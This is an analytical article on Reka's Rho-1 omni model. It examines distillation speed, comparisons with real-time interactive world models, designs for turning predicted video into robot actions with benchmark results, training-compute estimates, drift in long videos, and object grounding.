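Reka also stored the weights at lower precision. At two bytes each, 30 billion parameters take up 60 gigabytes, and one byte each would halve that. Lower-precision numbers also take less time to move and multiply. Reka did the same for the text encoder, a separate network that turns the user's instruction into numbers for the video model. Rho-1's understanding stream should make a separate encoder unnecessary.

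Reka reports "no major degradation" in quality in a blind human evaluation, where people compare clips without knowing which model made them, so their expectations of each model can't bias them. This is the right kind of test, since automatic scores often miss faults that people notice at once. But Reka doesn't give the number of judges, the prompts, or how often people preferred each model. The result could still include minor degradation, and people who judge short clips wouldn't notice problems that only appear after several minutes of continuous video.

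### Rho-1's speed

Before distillation, the base model ran at a median of 0.79 times real time and took about six seconds to start, according to Reka's own measurements cited in news coverage of the release. Distillation cut the denoising steps from 99 to eight. Gen-ai.news reports that the distilled model generates a 5.3-second clip in about one second.

The figure of 0.79 is ambiguous. It could mean that the base model generates 0.79 seconds of video per second of computing, which is slower than playback. But engineers sometimes report the inverse, computing time per second of video, and a figure below 1 would then mean the base model is already faster than playback.

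The six-second start fits the first reading better. A 5.3-second clip would take 5.3 ÷ 0.79, or 6.7 seconds, to generate on that reading, and 5.3 × 0.79, or 4.2 seconds, on the other. A model that denoises a whole clip at once can't show anything until the clip is finished, so playback should start after roughly the full generation time. Six seconds is closer to 6.7 than to 4.2, though Reka may have measured the start on a clip of a different length.

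If 0.79 is a speed relative to real time, playback of consecutive 5.3-second clips from the base model would freeze for about 1.4 seconds after each clip. The figure is a median, so half of the measured runs were even slower. A live system has to keep up nearly all the time, so its slowest runs matter more than its typical one.

The distilled model, at about one second for the same clip, has a speed of 5.3. That makes it 6.7 times as fast as the base model, although it takes only about a twelfth as many steps. The likely reason is that part of the work has nothing to do with denoising and takes the same time in both versions. If this fixed part takes *c* seconds and each step takes *s* seconds, then:

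base model: *c* + 99*s* = 6.7

distilled model: *c* + 8*s* = 1.0

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 91*s* = 5.7, so each step takes about 0.063 seconds. The distilled model's eight steps take half a second, and the fixed time *c* is the other half second.

This estimate assumes that Reka timed both versions on the same hardware, with clips of the same length, resolution and frame rate, and that each step takes the same time in both. If the base model used guidance with two passes per step and the distilled model needs only one, the fixed time rises to about 0.76 seconds. If "about one second" means 0.9 to 1.1 seconds, the fixed time could be between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds. On the other reading of 0.79, distillation made the model only 4.2 times as fast, and the fixed time would be about 0.7 seconds.

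Further distillation can save only so much time, because part of the generation time is fixed, whatever its exact length. Halving the steps again, from eight to four, would cut the time to generate the clip from one second to about 0.75 seconds. To go much faster, Reka would have to speed up the rest of the system, as it did for its larger video model. The rest probably includes processing the prompt and decoding the latents into pixels.

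The wait for a clip may also include time spent writing text. In the lighthouse session, Rho-1 wrote some reasoning and a shot plan before each clip, one token at a time. At 150 tokens per second, a 150-token plan alone would take a full second, so the one-second figure probably leaves the plan out, and a user in a conversation would wait longer.

The effect of distillation on Rho-1's quality is still unclear. As gen-ai.news points out, distillation usually gives up some quality for speed, and outsiders need to test the model to find out how much. Reka's blind evaluation of the 30-billion-parameter model doesn't show this, because Rho-1 is a different network that also has to produce text and robot actions. It is also uncertain which version made the lighthouse clips, although Reka's diagram beside them shows the distilled model's eight passes.

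### How Rho-1 compares with interactive world models

Reka wants Rho-1 to do more than generate clips quickly. Reka's paper, *Rho-1*, describes the model's output as an evolving world that becomes "a persistent, interactive simulation" when a user steers it with real-time controls. Several companies already offer similar systems.

Genie 3 set the standard in August 2025 by letting users move through a generated world at 720p and 24 frames per second, and type instructions to change the weather or add characters. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes. The version that reached paying customers in January 2026 was more limited. Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) write in *Project Genie* that it stopped after 60 seconds, sometimes responded slowly to controls, and didn't yet let users change the world with text.

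Google announced Genie 3's successor, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026 and opened it to trusted testers, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、リアルタイムで世界を生成・操作できるAIモデル「Genie 4」発表* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes photorealistic worlds that users can explore and reshape in real time. 杨 (2026) reports in DoNews's *谷歌新一代世界模型 Genie 4 发布，可生成 120 秒时长内容* that a simulation lasts two minutes, up from about one. That is twice the limit of the public Genie 3 prototype, but no longer than the several minutes Google DeepMind had claimed for Genie 3 itself.

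The DoNews article also shows why the different delays need separate names. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who tried Genie 4 early, got a city of robots and horses from a one-sentence prompt within a minute. He then added a dragon and a friendly otter while the simulation was running. A minute would be a long wait for a first frame, but a world feels interactive if additions like the dragon appear soon after the user requests them.

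Google's Genie 4 relies on separate Gemini models that plan in the background to keep the generated world consistent, according to gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026), but longer sessions still show visible faults. Reka instead uses one network for both planning and drawing.

Other companies set no time limit. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) presented a family of models that generate video frame by frame in real time, with separate versions for explorable worlds, talking characters and robots. GWM Worlds 2, which followed in September 2026, adds sound and more detailed control. Users describe what should stay the same, such as the setting and the laws of physics, then give timed instructions to individual characters or the scene. They can also assign frequent actions to keys.

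World Labs concentrates on static scenes. Its *RTFM* (2025) introduced a model that ran at interactive speed on a single H100 and, by the company's account, always preserved a scene while the user looked away. The model's much larger successor, Atlas, streams up to 15 frames per second from cloud servers in the Frameboy demonstration. The user moves only the camera, which makes consistency easier because the model can rely on existing views of the scene and doesn't have to predict the consequences of events such as a flood or a sword fight. World Labs concedes that running Atlas this way is expensive compared with ordinary 3D graphics on the user's own computer.

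Orbis, from the company Visko, has the highest reported resolution. According to gen-ai.news' *Visko launches Orbis, a new real-time AI video model* (2026), it streams 4K video and accepts new prompts without stopping. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so this would be a large advance, but a news item about a launch is weak evidence.

| System | Picture | Length of a session | Control while it runs |
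|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 (August 2025) | 720p, 24 frames per second | A few minutes | Movement and text |
| GWM Worlds 2 (September 2026) | 720p, 24 frames per second | No preset limit | Text and camera |
| Orbis (September 2026) | 4K in real time | Continuous stream | Text |
| Genie 4 (October 2026) | Photorealistic, in real time | Two minutes | Movement, camera and text |
| Atlas in Frameboy (November 2026) | Up to 15 frames per second | Continuous stream | Camera |
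| Reka's 30-billion-parameter model | 720p, 24 frames per second | Continuous stream | Text |

The session lengths aren't directly comparable. Google's figure of a few minutes for Genie 3 is how long a world stays consistent. "No preset limit" means only that the software doesn't stop the video, and the scene may have changed beyond recognition long before the user leaves.

Rho-1 is hard to place in this table because Reka's speed figures are for separate clips. Its distilled model is more than fast enough for real-time video, even allowing for the cap on its resolution, but it would respond slowly to instructions. If Reka joined 5.3-second clips into a stream, a new instruction would take between 1 and 6.3 seconds to appear. That delay might be acceptable for changing the weather in a scene, but it would be too long for steering a drone.

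Shorter segments would reduce the delay before an instruction appears, up to a point. Suppose every segment still took a fixed half-second, plus denoising time proportional to its length. A segment of *L* seconds would then take 0.5 + 0.094*L* seconds to generate. To keep up with playback, *L* would have to be at least 0.55 seconds, and at that length an instruction would take between about 0.55 and 1.1 seconds to appear. Reka could probably do better, because some of the fixed half-second, such as the time spent decoding, should shrink with shorter segments. But for the picture to respond to each key press, Reka would have to generate each segment in a small fraction of a second.

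## From predicted video to robot actions

A robot arm's motors need numerical commands, such as how far to turn each joint in the next twentieth of a second. A model that generates video therefore needs a way to convert that video into commands before it can control a robot. Developers have tried several methods, and their choice affects both how much video a model can learn from and how quickly the robot reacts.

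### Three designs for one task

Suppose a robot arm has one camera above a table and another on its wrist, and receives the instruction "put the cup on the plate".

A vision-language-action model is a policy built on a model that reads images and text. It takes the two camera pictures and the instruction, and outputs the next second or so of movement, for example moving 12 centimetres left and 8 down, then closing the gripper. It does not have to predict what the cup will look like in the gripper. Developers of newer designs often compare their results with π0.5, a vision-language-action model with 3.3 billion parameters.

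In another design, a video model acts as a planner and generates a short clip of the arm reaching for the cup. A second model, called an inverse dynamics model, compares each frame with the next and infers which movements would cause the change. If the gripper is 15 pixels further left in the second frame, the model works out how far each joint has to turn to move it there. This division lets the planner work without information about motors and the inverse dynamics model work without information about what objects are for.

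A world action model predicts the frames and the movements in one system. It generates pictures of the fingers closing around the cup, along with the movements that go with them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, describe one called LingBot-VA 2.0, from the robotics company Robbyant. They write its prediction as a product of two probabilities, which in simplified form is:

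*p*(next frames, actions | past) = *p*(next frames | past) × *p*(actions | past, next frames)

The past consists of the earlier frames and actions, and both predictions also depend on the instruction. The first factor is video prediction and the second is inverse dynamics, so this kind of world action model does the same two jobs as a planner and a translator. But its two parts train together and share attention, so the action part can use the video part's internal state as well as its finished frames. Some world action models, such as DreamZero, denoise frames and actions together in one sequence.

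The main advantage of predicting frames is that a model can learn it from ordinary video. Recordings of robots with their movements attached are scarcer and more expensive. A phone recording of someone putting a cup on a plate shows how a cup moves when a hand grips it, but it contains no joint angles, so it is hard to use for training a vision-language-action model. The main drawback is that pictures take far more tokens than movements, so a world action model has much more to compute before the arm can move.

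### What Reka showed

Reka demonstrated robot control with Rho-1 only in simulation, on a set of robot-arm tasks called LIBERO. The same weights predicted future camera frames and output the arm's movements, with no separate planner, which makes Rho-1 a world action model. The demonstration is evidence that Rho-1 can control a simulated arm, but it is unclear how often it completed the tasks.

It is also unclear how much the movements depend on the predicted frames. If Rho-1 generates the frames first and works out the movements from them, better video prediction should improve robot control. But one network can also produce frames and movements as separate outputs from the same observation. In that case, Rho-1 would generate movements much as a vision-language-action model does, and the predicted video would mainly be useful to people watching. Running the same tasks with and without frame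 prediction would help show which is true.

*Rho-1* describes actions as tokens, which fits two standard ways of encoding them. The first divides the range of each movement into bins and gives each bin its own token, which a text head can predict as if it were a word. If the hand can shift by up to 5 centimetres in either direction and there are 256 bins, each bin is about 0.4 millimetres wide. Rounding to the middle of a bin introduces an error of at most 0.2 millimetres, which hardly matters when handling a cup. The number of tokens is more of a problem. If each control step needs seven numbers and the robot takes 20 steps per second, the model must generate 70 tokens one after another for half a second of movement.

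The second way is to denoise a whole stretch of continuous movements at once, as Microsoft's robot models do. LingBot-VA 2.0 also does this, using 30 numbers for each control step and setting any that don't apply to a particular robot to zero. It has separate weights for actions and video, with about 0.6 billion parameters for actions and 13 billion for video, and the two sets share attention. If Reka took the same approach, Rho-1 would have a third stream in addition to the two in its diagram of the lighthouse session, which involved no robot.

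Reka's plans go beyond this kind of control. When Reka announced its merger with Moonvalley in June, Malinowski said that simulating motion and physics would let robots reason about consequences before they act. A world action model needs to predict only one future and the movements for it. To weigh consequences, a robot would have to predict several futures, score them and choose the best. For example, it could predict what happens if it grips the cup by the handle, the rim or the side, then choose the grip that keeps the cup upright. The faster version of Rho-1 reportedly takes one second per clip, so generating predictions for five options one at a time would take five seconds. LIBERO tasks can be completed without comparing futures, so success on them wouldn't show that Rho-1 can make such comparisons.

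### What a LIBERO score proves

Developers usually report results on 40 LIBERO tasks, in four groups of ten. One group varies the arrangement of the same objects, another varies the objects, and a third varies the goal. The last group has longer tasks that combine several actions. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations, in which a person steered the simulated arm. Developers train the policy on these, then count how often it succeeds at the same tasks from slightly different starting positions.

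Leading models now complete about 97 to 99% of attempts. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, a vision-language-action model, averages 98.7%. Tests commonly use 50 attempts at each of the 40 tasks, so that average means 26 failures in 2,000, compared with 60 for a model at 97%. This leaves almost no room for a better design to show its advantage. Even a perfect score for Rho-1 would be little evidence that predicting frames helps, because models that don't predict them already score almost as high.

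A high score can also come from memorising the scenes. In 2025 researchers published two altered versions of the benchmark to test for this. LIBERO-Plus changes factors such as the camera angle, the arm's starting position, the lighting, the layout and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. The models coped well with new wording, but further tests suggested that this was because they largely ignored the instructions. On LIBERO-PRO, models that had scored above 90% on the original tasks fell to zero.

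These collapses make sense if a policy has learned where to move but not what to look for. If the cup is always on the left side of the table in the demonstrations, a movement to the left will succeed whether or not the network has found the cup. A world action model may be somewhat protected against this, because its predicted frames have to continue from the current picture, which shows the cup in its new position. But it could still generate a clip of the arm closing its fingers on empty air. Testing Rho-1 on altered scenes would be much more informative than its score on the original ones.

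Simulation leaves out the effect of slow computation, which matters especially for a large video model. A simulator can pause while the policy computes its next movement, but on a real table, a rolling cup keeps moving during that time.

A good LIBERO result would still suggest that Reka could train a network on language, images and video without losing the precision a robot arm needs. A poor result would be more surprising, since many models do well on LIBERO, and would suggest that combining so many abilities makes the model worse at controlling robots.

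### LingBot-VA 2.0: a video model built for robots

Robbyant, like Reka, trained its video and action network from scratch. The network, LingBot-VA 2.0, has about 15.3 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion of them for each token. Zhang and colleagues argue that most developers of world action models are wrong to start with a model made for attractive video and add actions afterwards. Such a model usually relies on bidirectional attention, which draws on later frames that a robot doesn't have. LingBot-VA 2.0 therefore learns from the beginning to predict each stretch of video only from what came before.

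Its training also makes use of video in which nobody recorded the movements. One network receives two consecutive latents and compresses the change between them into a short list of numbers, called a latent action. Another has to reconstruct the second latent from the first and that list:

latent action = *q*(*z*₁, *z*₂)

reconstructed *z*₂ = *f*(*z*₁, latent action)

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the two latents, and *q* and *f* are the two networks. The list is too short for *q* to copy the whole second picture into it, so the training favours a description of what changed, such as the gripper and the cup moving left together. The main model can then learn to predict latent actions from web video. Robot recordings are still needed to connect these changes to the motors of a particular robot.

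Video filmed from a person's viewpoint needs another conversion, because a hand has many more joints than a gripper. Zhang and colleagues treat the thumb as one jaw of a gripper and the four fingers as the other, and record the distance between them as a single number. They keep the hand's position and orientation unchanged. An example of a person picking up a cup then has the same format as one of a robot doing so. The model still has separate input and output layers for people and robots, because they move differently. The team's collection contains thousands of hours of such footage from more than 600 people. Reka could use its own 10,000 hours of household footage in a similar way if it has accurate hand positions for that footage.

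On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, LingBot-VA 2.0 succeeded in 93.8% of attempts in clean scenes and 93.4% in scenes with random variations. The figures for π0.5 were 82.7% and 76.8%. Both models had trained on 25,000 demonstrations from varied scenes, ten times as many as from clean ones. LingBot-VA 2.0's small drop therefore shows that it can handle kinds of variation it has practised, which is easier than handling new ones, and isn't evidence of the robustness that policies lacked on the altered versions of LIBERO.

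The advantage over π0.5 averages about 14 percentage points, but not all of it comes from predicting frames, because the two models also differ in size, pretraining data and much else. Robbyant's earlier LingBot-VA, which also predicts frames, averaged 92.2%, so the new training method added little on this benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also tested LingBot-VA 2.0 on real robots, which Reka has yet to do with Rho-1. They collected 20 demonstrations for each of four tasks: sorting fruit into a basket, putting pens in a cup, tidying objects into a drawer, and a sequence of moves with a plate and a paper pad. They used one set of weights for all four. LingBot-VA 2.0 did better overall than π0.5 and the earlier LingBot-VA, and its lead over π0.5 was clearest in longer tasks with continuous movement. Robbyant chose the tasks and ran the comparison itself, but the tests did include real friction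 and delays.

To reduce the delays, the model predicts the next stretch of movement while the arm is still carrying out the current one. The camera frames from the end of the current movement don't exist yet, so the model predicts them, stores them in its KV cache and plans from there. The software replaces the predicted frames with real ones as soon as they arrive, because otherwise the model's plans would soon stop matching the real scene. For example, if the model predicts that the cup is in the gripper but the cup has slipped, the movement it has already prepared may be wrong. The next movement is then planned from a real frame that shows the fallen cup.

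Robbyant gives the resulting speed as 225 hertz, or 225 control steps per second. Each prediction takes 142 milliseconds and covers 32 control steps, so the model can produce only about seven new plans per second. That is still fast enough to play air hockey, one of Robbyant's demonstrations.

LingBot-VA 2.0 has a separate planner, a vision-language model that runs about twice a second. It receives the overall goal, three recent images and a list of completed steps, then checks whether the current step is finished and writes the next instruction. For clearing a table, the first instruction might be to put the cup on the plate, and the next to put the spoon in the drawer. Rho-1 ran without a planner in Reka's demonstration, but most LIBERO tasks are short enough not to need one. Clearing a whole table would better test whether the network's own reasoning can replace a planner.

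### FLUX 3 Action and a harder benchmark

RoboLab-120 is also a simulation, but current models are far from mastering it. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) reports that the company's 7-billion-parameter world action model leads the benchmark with a success rate of 42.9%. The company, best known for image generators, pretrained the underlying model on video, images and audio, then trained it jointly on video and actions before adapting it to a specific robot. Anyone can download the model's weights, unlike those of Rho-1.

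| Model | Design | Parameters | RoboLab-120 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Action | World action model | 7 billion | 42.9% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | World action model | 16 billion | 36.8% |
| π0.5 | Vision-language-action model | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |
| DreamZero | World action model | 14 billion | 25.7% |
| Cosmos 3 Edge | World action model | 4 billion | 22.9% |
| π0-FAST | Vision-language-action model | 3 billion | 15.5% |
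| GR00T N1.6 | Vision-language-action model | 3 billion | 7.2% |
| π0 | Vision-language-action model | 3.3 billion | 5.0% |

The table includes only models with public weights, so it leaves out BiMind, a vision-language-action model that reached 33.3%. World action models take the first two places, but π0.5 beats two others, one of them more than four times its size. Predicting frames seems to help the best models, but it doesn't guarantee a good policy. Black Forest Labs considers the fine-tuning method as important as the weights.

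The scores also suggest that Reka could have used either of two methods to encode Rho-1's actions without putting it at an obvious disadvantage. The closely related π0 and π0-FAST differ mainly in that π0 denoises continuous movements while π0-FAST predicts compressed action tokens one at a time. π0-FAST scored three times as high as π0 here, but π0.5, which denoises movements as π0 does, beat both.

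Black Forest Labs measured how much processing time the extra video prediction adds. On an NVIDIA B200 chip, Cosmos 3 Nano needs about 4.7 times as much processing time as π0.5 for each second of robot movement. FLUX 3 Action largely avoids this increase through distillation. A version that takes one denoising step needs about 0.015 seconds of processing per second of movement, compared with 0.032 for π0.5, and scored 38.3%, still ahead of Cosmos 3 Nano.

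A robot using FLUX 3 Action wouldn't necessarily react sooner, however. Both FLUX 3 Action and π0.5 take about 0.03 seconds to make a plan, but FLUX 3 Action's plan covers 2.13 seconds of movement and π0.5's covers one second, so the saving comes from planning less often. If the arm carries out the whole 2.13-second plan before looking again, a cup that slips after half a second could go unnoticed for another 1.6 seconds. The robot can look sooner by abandoning the rest of the plan, but then it loses some of the saving.

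Black Forest Labs also combined FLUX 3 Action, a specialised model that controls movements, with large reasoning models that handle longer-term planning. Faster control made these combinations up to 54% more successful per dollar. Like Robbyant, the company got good results from dividing the work this way.

Runway's *Praxis-1* is another world action model with public weights, built to use what the company's video models have learned to control real robots. Like Rho-1, it comes from a developer of real-time video generators.

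### A case for keeping the planner separate

All these models are trained on video and action together. In *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies*, Li, Kim and colleagues separate the two. Their system, VERA, developed mainly at MIT, uses a video model with 14 billion parameters as the planner. To connect it to a robot, they leave the video model unchanged and train only an inverse dynamics model for each type of robot.

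That inverse dynamics model relies on the robot's Jacobian, a table of how far each part of the machine moves when each joint turns slightly. In the simplest case, with one joint and one point on the gripper:

shift in the picture = *J* × turn of the joint

If turning the joint one degree moves the gripper 5 pixels left, *J* is 5. If the gripper is 15 pixels further left in the next frame of the planned video, the joint should turn 15 ÷ 5, or 3 degrees. A real arm has several joints and many visible points, so the software looks for the combination of turns that best reproduces all the shifts. The values in the table also change as the arm bends, and the model has to predict them from the camera pictures.

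This built-in geometry helps most with complicated robots. Li and colleagues compared their model with inverse dynamics models that had to learn how pictures relate to movements without it. Their model was more accurate with the same amount of data, and its advantage grew with the number of joints. The same planner controlled both a Panda arm and a robot hand with 16 movable joints, which turned a cube clockwise or counterclockwise on request. The arm also completed six tasks on real hardware, such as putting a tennis ball in a bowl, without training on those tasks.

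In the most interesting test for Rho-1's design, Li and colleagues placed a blue button behind a wall, visible to only one of three cameras, and an orange button nearby as a distraction. They asked the robot to push the blue one. VERA's planner generated a path around the wall, and the arm pressed the button. DreamZero, which learned video and actions jointly, failed. Its predicted video also stopped short of the button, so the mistake was already in the video.

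Li and colleagues suggest that joint training may dilute the visual reasoning that a video model starts with. If so, this could also hurt Rho-1, whose weights serve even more purposes than DreamZero's. But the evidence is a single scene, and the two systems may differ in other ways, such as their training data. Size is an unlikely explanation, since DreamZero also has 14 billion parameters. Researchers could run a stronger test by taking two copies of one video model, training the first jointly with actions, giving the second a separate inverse dynamics model, and comparing them on many hidden objects.

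A separate inverse dynamics model is also limited to what the frames show. A gripper squeezing a paper cup just hard enough looks almost the same as one about to crush it, so a planned video can be correct in every visible detail and still not determine how tightly to grip. A jointly trained model can learn this from recorded robot movements if they include the gripper's force or at least how far it tried to close. VERA's approach is most convincing for tasks where position matters more than force, such as pushing buttons.

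### Do robots need predicted pictures?

Much of the detail a video model learns to predict makes no difference to a robot, such as the grain of the table or the reflection on a cup. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this matters by training two 1.3-billion-parameter world action models from scratch. One used the standard latents from a video generator. The other used latents from an encoder trained to capture what the picture shows and how it changes from frame to frame, as well as its visual detail. The second model completed 86.6% of the easier RoboTwin attempts and 83.1% of the harder ones, compared with 78.0% and 76.0% for the model with standard latents.

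This is a problem for any omni model that also has to make attractive videos. Reka needs latents with enough visual detail to produce a convincing snowstorm, while a policy would benefit more from latents that accurately record where the cup is. The same latents can serve both aims, since the improved latents can still be turned back into pictures. But a developer who builds only robots can favour control whenever the two aims conflict.

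Even with good latents, a model can predict video accurately while learning very little about movement. At 50 frames per second, a cup moving at 10 centimetres per second travels only 2 millimetres between frames, so a copy of the last frame is already a good prediction of the next. A low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how things move. To make copying less effective, Zhang and colleagues had the model predict three further stretches of video as well as the next one. The model then needed 20,000 training steps to reach the success rate that had previously taken 45,000.

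Ordinary video also represents depth poorly. From a camera directly above the table, a cup resting on a plate looks much like one held 2 centimetres above it, but a robot should let go only in the first case. *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a 6-billion-parameter world action model predict three-dimensional positions and object identities along with colour images. The paper reports up to two to six times the success of the strongest competing models on real tasks requiring two arms and great precision.

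Flex-π can also skip some or all of these predictions. Yan and colleagues randomly left out some of the data streams during training, so the model works with whichever ones remain. With the same weights, a user can have it output only movements when speed matters, or predict everything when success matters more. This would be a sensible option for Rho-1 too. If the fast version does nearly as well on a task, the main benefit of video probably came during training, and the robot doesn't need to generate any while it works.

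A policy may get some of that benefit without training on future frames. *AdaPolicy* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to look ahead by predicting its next stretch of movements instead. To put a cup on a plate, such a policy has to take account of where the arm will go after the grasp, which could influence how it grips the cup. Movements take up far less data than pictures, so predicting them requires much less computation. However, this method can't learn from video without recorded movements, and the large supply of such video is the best reason to expect a model like Rho-1 to do well on tasks that no robot has demonstrated.

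## The limits Reka admits, and whether scale would remove them

Reka admits four limits in the preview of Rho-1. Long videos drift, meaning the scene gradually loses its structure. The model doesn't reliably ground objects across a video, so it may link a word to the wrong object. Edits work for some prompts and fail for others. Rho-1 generates nothing larger than 672 by 384 pixels. According to news coverage of the release, Reka attributes these limits largely to the scale of its training run and its data. If that is right, a larger run on more video should remove most of them. But a limit that comes from the training method, or from the cost of running the model, could persist in a much larger Rho-1.

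### The size of the training run

Reka reportedly trained Rho-1 on 320 NVIDIA H100 chips for about three months. Over 90 days, that is 320 × 24 × 90, or about 690,000 GPU-hours. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real runs reach only part of that, because the chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At an assumed 40%, the total is:

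691,200 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 10²⁴ operations

The estimate would be about 0.7 × 10²⁴ at 30% and 1.2 × 10²⁴ at 50%, so it is good enough for rough comparisons.

ByteDance trained Seaweed-7B, a 2025 video generator with 7 billion parameters, in 665,000 H100-hours, almost the same chip time as Reka used for Rho-1. ByteDance used all of it for video generation, while Reka had to divide its hours among language, image and video understanding, generation and robot control.

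ByteDance's omni model BAGEL is a closer match. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. With 7 billion active parameters and 5.1 trillion tokens, BAGEL's training took about 0.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of Rho-1's. But BAGEL started with the weights of a 7-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which Alibaba had trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, using roughly another 0.75 × 10²⁴ operations. Together, that is nearly Rho-1's total. Reka trained Rho-1 from scratch, so it had to use computation to teach it language skills that ByteDance got from Alibaba's model.

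So Reka has a point about scale. The run was ordinary in size for a model of this kind, and it had a lot to cover. It also used fewer chips than Reka had used in the past. VentureBeat's *Reka releases Reka Core* quotes Yi Tay, then the company's chief scientist, as writing that Reka used "thousands of H100s" to develop Reka Core in 2024.

Reka raised $110 million in 2025, so it could probably afford to test its claim. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the chips for Rho-1's run would have cost about $1.7 million. A run ten times as large would cost about $17 million, before salaries and data.

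### Drift in long videos

Suppose a user keeps extending the lighthouse video, one clip at a time. In the last frame of the first clip, the edges of the red stripes are slightly smudged. The model starts the second clip from that frame, so the second clip keeps the smudge and adds more. After a minute the stripes may have merged into a pink column. Other common signs of drift are colours that become too strong, textures that lose their detail and movement that slows to a stop.

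A simple formula shows how the errors feed back:

new error = *k* × old error + *d*

Here *d* is the error that each segment adds, and *k* is the factor by which the existing error is multiplied from one segment to the next. Suppose each segment lasts five seconds and *d* is 1%. If *k* is 1, the errors add up to 12% after a minute. If *k* is 1.1, each segment makes the earlier errors worse, and the total after a minute is 21%. If *k* is 0.8, each segment corrects some of the earlier errors, and the total never rises above 5%, however long the video runs.

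One number can't fully describe real drift, but the formula helps in judging Reka's claim. A larger model trained on more data should make smaller fresh errors, which lowers *d*. With *d* halved and *k* still at 1.1, the error reaches 21% after about 17 segments instead of 12, so the user gets less than half a minute of extra video. Lowering *k* below 1 helps far more than halving *d*.

A high *k* usually means that the model trained only on real frames, which is the problem that self-forcing addresses. Self-Forcing++, a 2025 paper, refines that method. The student model generates a long video that has already started to degrade. A short stretch of it is cut out and noise is added, and a teacher model that can make only short clips shows how the stretch should look. The student therefore learns to recover from its own faults without long training videos. With a model of only 1.3 billion parameters,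 less than a tenth of Rho-1's size, the researchers extended five-second clips to videos of up to 4 minutes and 15 seconds. They needed much more training computation to reach that length, so scale did help, but they used it to train the model to recover from errors.

Researchers often measure drift by scoring the picture quality of the first 15% and the last 15% of a video's frames and taking the difference. A video whose score falls from 70 to 55 has drifted by 15 points. But a video that freezes after the first second gets a perfect result, so a fair test also has to measure movement.

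Google's results suggest that drift is hard to eliminate even with far more computing power than Reka has. *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the abstract for a talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, reports that Genie 3 stays consistent for "minutes" of continuous interaction. That was a marked improvement on earlier models, but its successor, Genie 4, still shows visible faults in longer sessions, even with other models planning in the background.

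Rho-1 may have an advantage if its shared state keeps the first picture of the lighthouse, because it can then attend to the original stripes as well as the smudged ones when it generates each later clip. That should lower *k*. Reka still reports drift, so the original picture is evidently not enough to prevent it, perhaps because Rho-1 had too little training in using earlier pictures this way.

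### Grounding objects across a video

Boxing the lighthouse was an easy case of grounding, because the picture was still and had one lighthouse in it. A harder case is a video of two identical white mugs on a table, in which the user asks Rho-1 to follow the left one. A hand passes in front of both mugs and swaps them. The model has to work out which mug is which from their movement, since their appearance no longer helps. A typical failure is a box that stays on the left side of the table and now surrounds the wrong mug. (Rho-1's slip in the lighthouse session, when its reasoning put the snow in the wrong clip, was a related mistake.)

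Researchers usually score a box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one is 50 pixels too far to the right, they share 5,000 square pixels out of 15,000, for a score of 0.33. Many tests require at least 0.5. For video, researchers average the score over the frames and may also check whether the model found the right start and end times.

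Reka has studied a related skill in other companies' models. In April 2026 it published PhysicalRealismBench-U, a benchmark that tests whether models notice physically impossible events in videos. Reka reported that the best model on the first version, which had 550 synthetic videos, was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an F1 score of 39.5%. The current version, described in Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench-U*, has 1,300 videos, and the best score is 60.1%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

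Reka made the videos in a robot simulator from NVIDIA. It rendered each of 600 scenes twice, once normally and once with a single violation. An object might vanish, appear from nowhere, change shape, hover, pass through something solid or start moving without a cause. Another 100 videos show an object going behind an obstacle and coming out normally, to test whether models report violations where there are none. Every object has a number, and every frame has a counter in the corner.

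For each video, the model answers a yes-or-no question about each of the six types of violation. A correct "yes" counts only if the model also gives the number of the right object and the right range of frames. A model that correctly reports a vanishing ball but identifies the wrong ball gets no credit, which makes the benchmark useful evidence about grounding.

The F1 score combines the two ways of being wrong:

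F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose a model finds and correctly explains 360 of the 600 violations, misses 240, and raises 240 false alarms. Its F1 is 720 ÷ 1,200, or 60%, about the level of the best model. Plain accuracy would be misleading. The right answer is "yes" for only 600 of the 7,800 questions, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 92% of the time.

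The rise from 39.5% to 60.1% is weaker evidence of progress than it seems, because much of it may come from changes in the test and its settings. Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench*, which describes the earlier version of the test, already lists GPT-5.5 among the models tested. The newer version uses different videos and adds a type of violation, and GPT-5.5 got its top score when it received the frames as individual images.

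The way a model receives the frames matters a lot. Reka put a random number on each of 120 frames and asked models to list all the numbers. Given the frames as a video, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 72% and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-plus recovered none. Given the same frames as separate images, both recovered all of them. Gemini also got 100% in video mode when the numbers were consecutive, so it was probably filling in numbers from frames it hadn't processed. A model that skips frames will sometimes miss the moment when two mugs change places.

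Other errors look like shortcuts. When an object vanished near the edge of the picture, models often answered that it had left the scene, even if it had been standing still. In 12 of the 108 combinations that Reka tried, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed movements when an object stayed in one place for many frames and then appeared somewhere else for only a few, but detected them when the order was reversed.

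The biggest improvement came from giving the models each object's position in every frame as text. On videos in which an object starts moving for no reason, this raised the F1 score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 by 141%. The model could already judge the physics but had trouble extracting the positions from the pixels.

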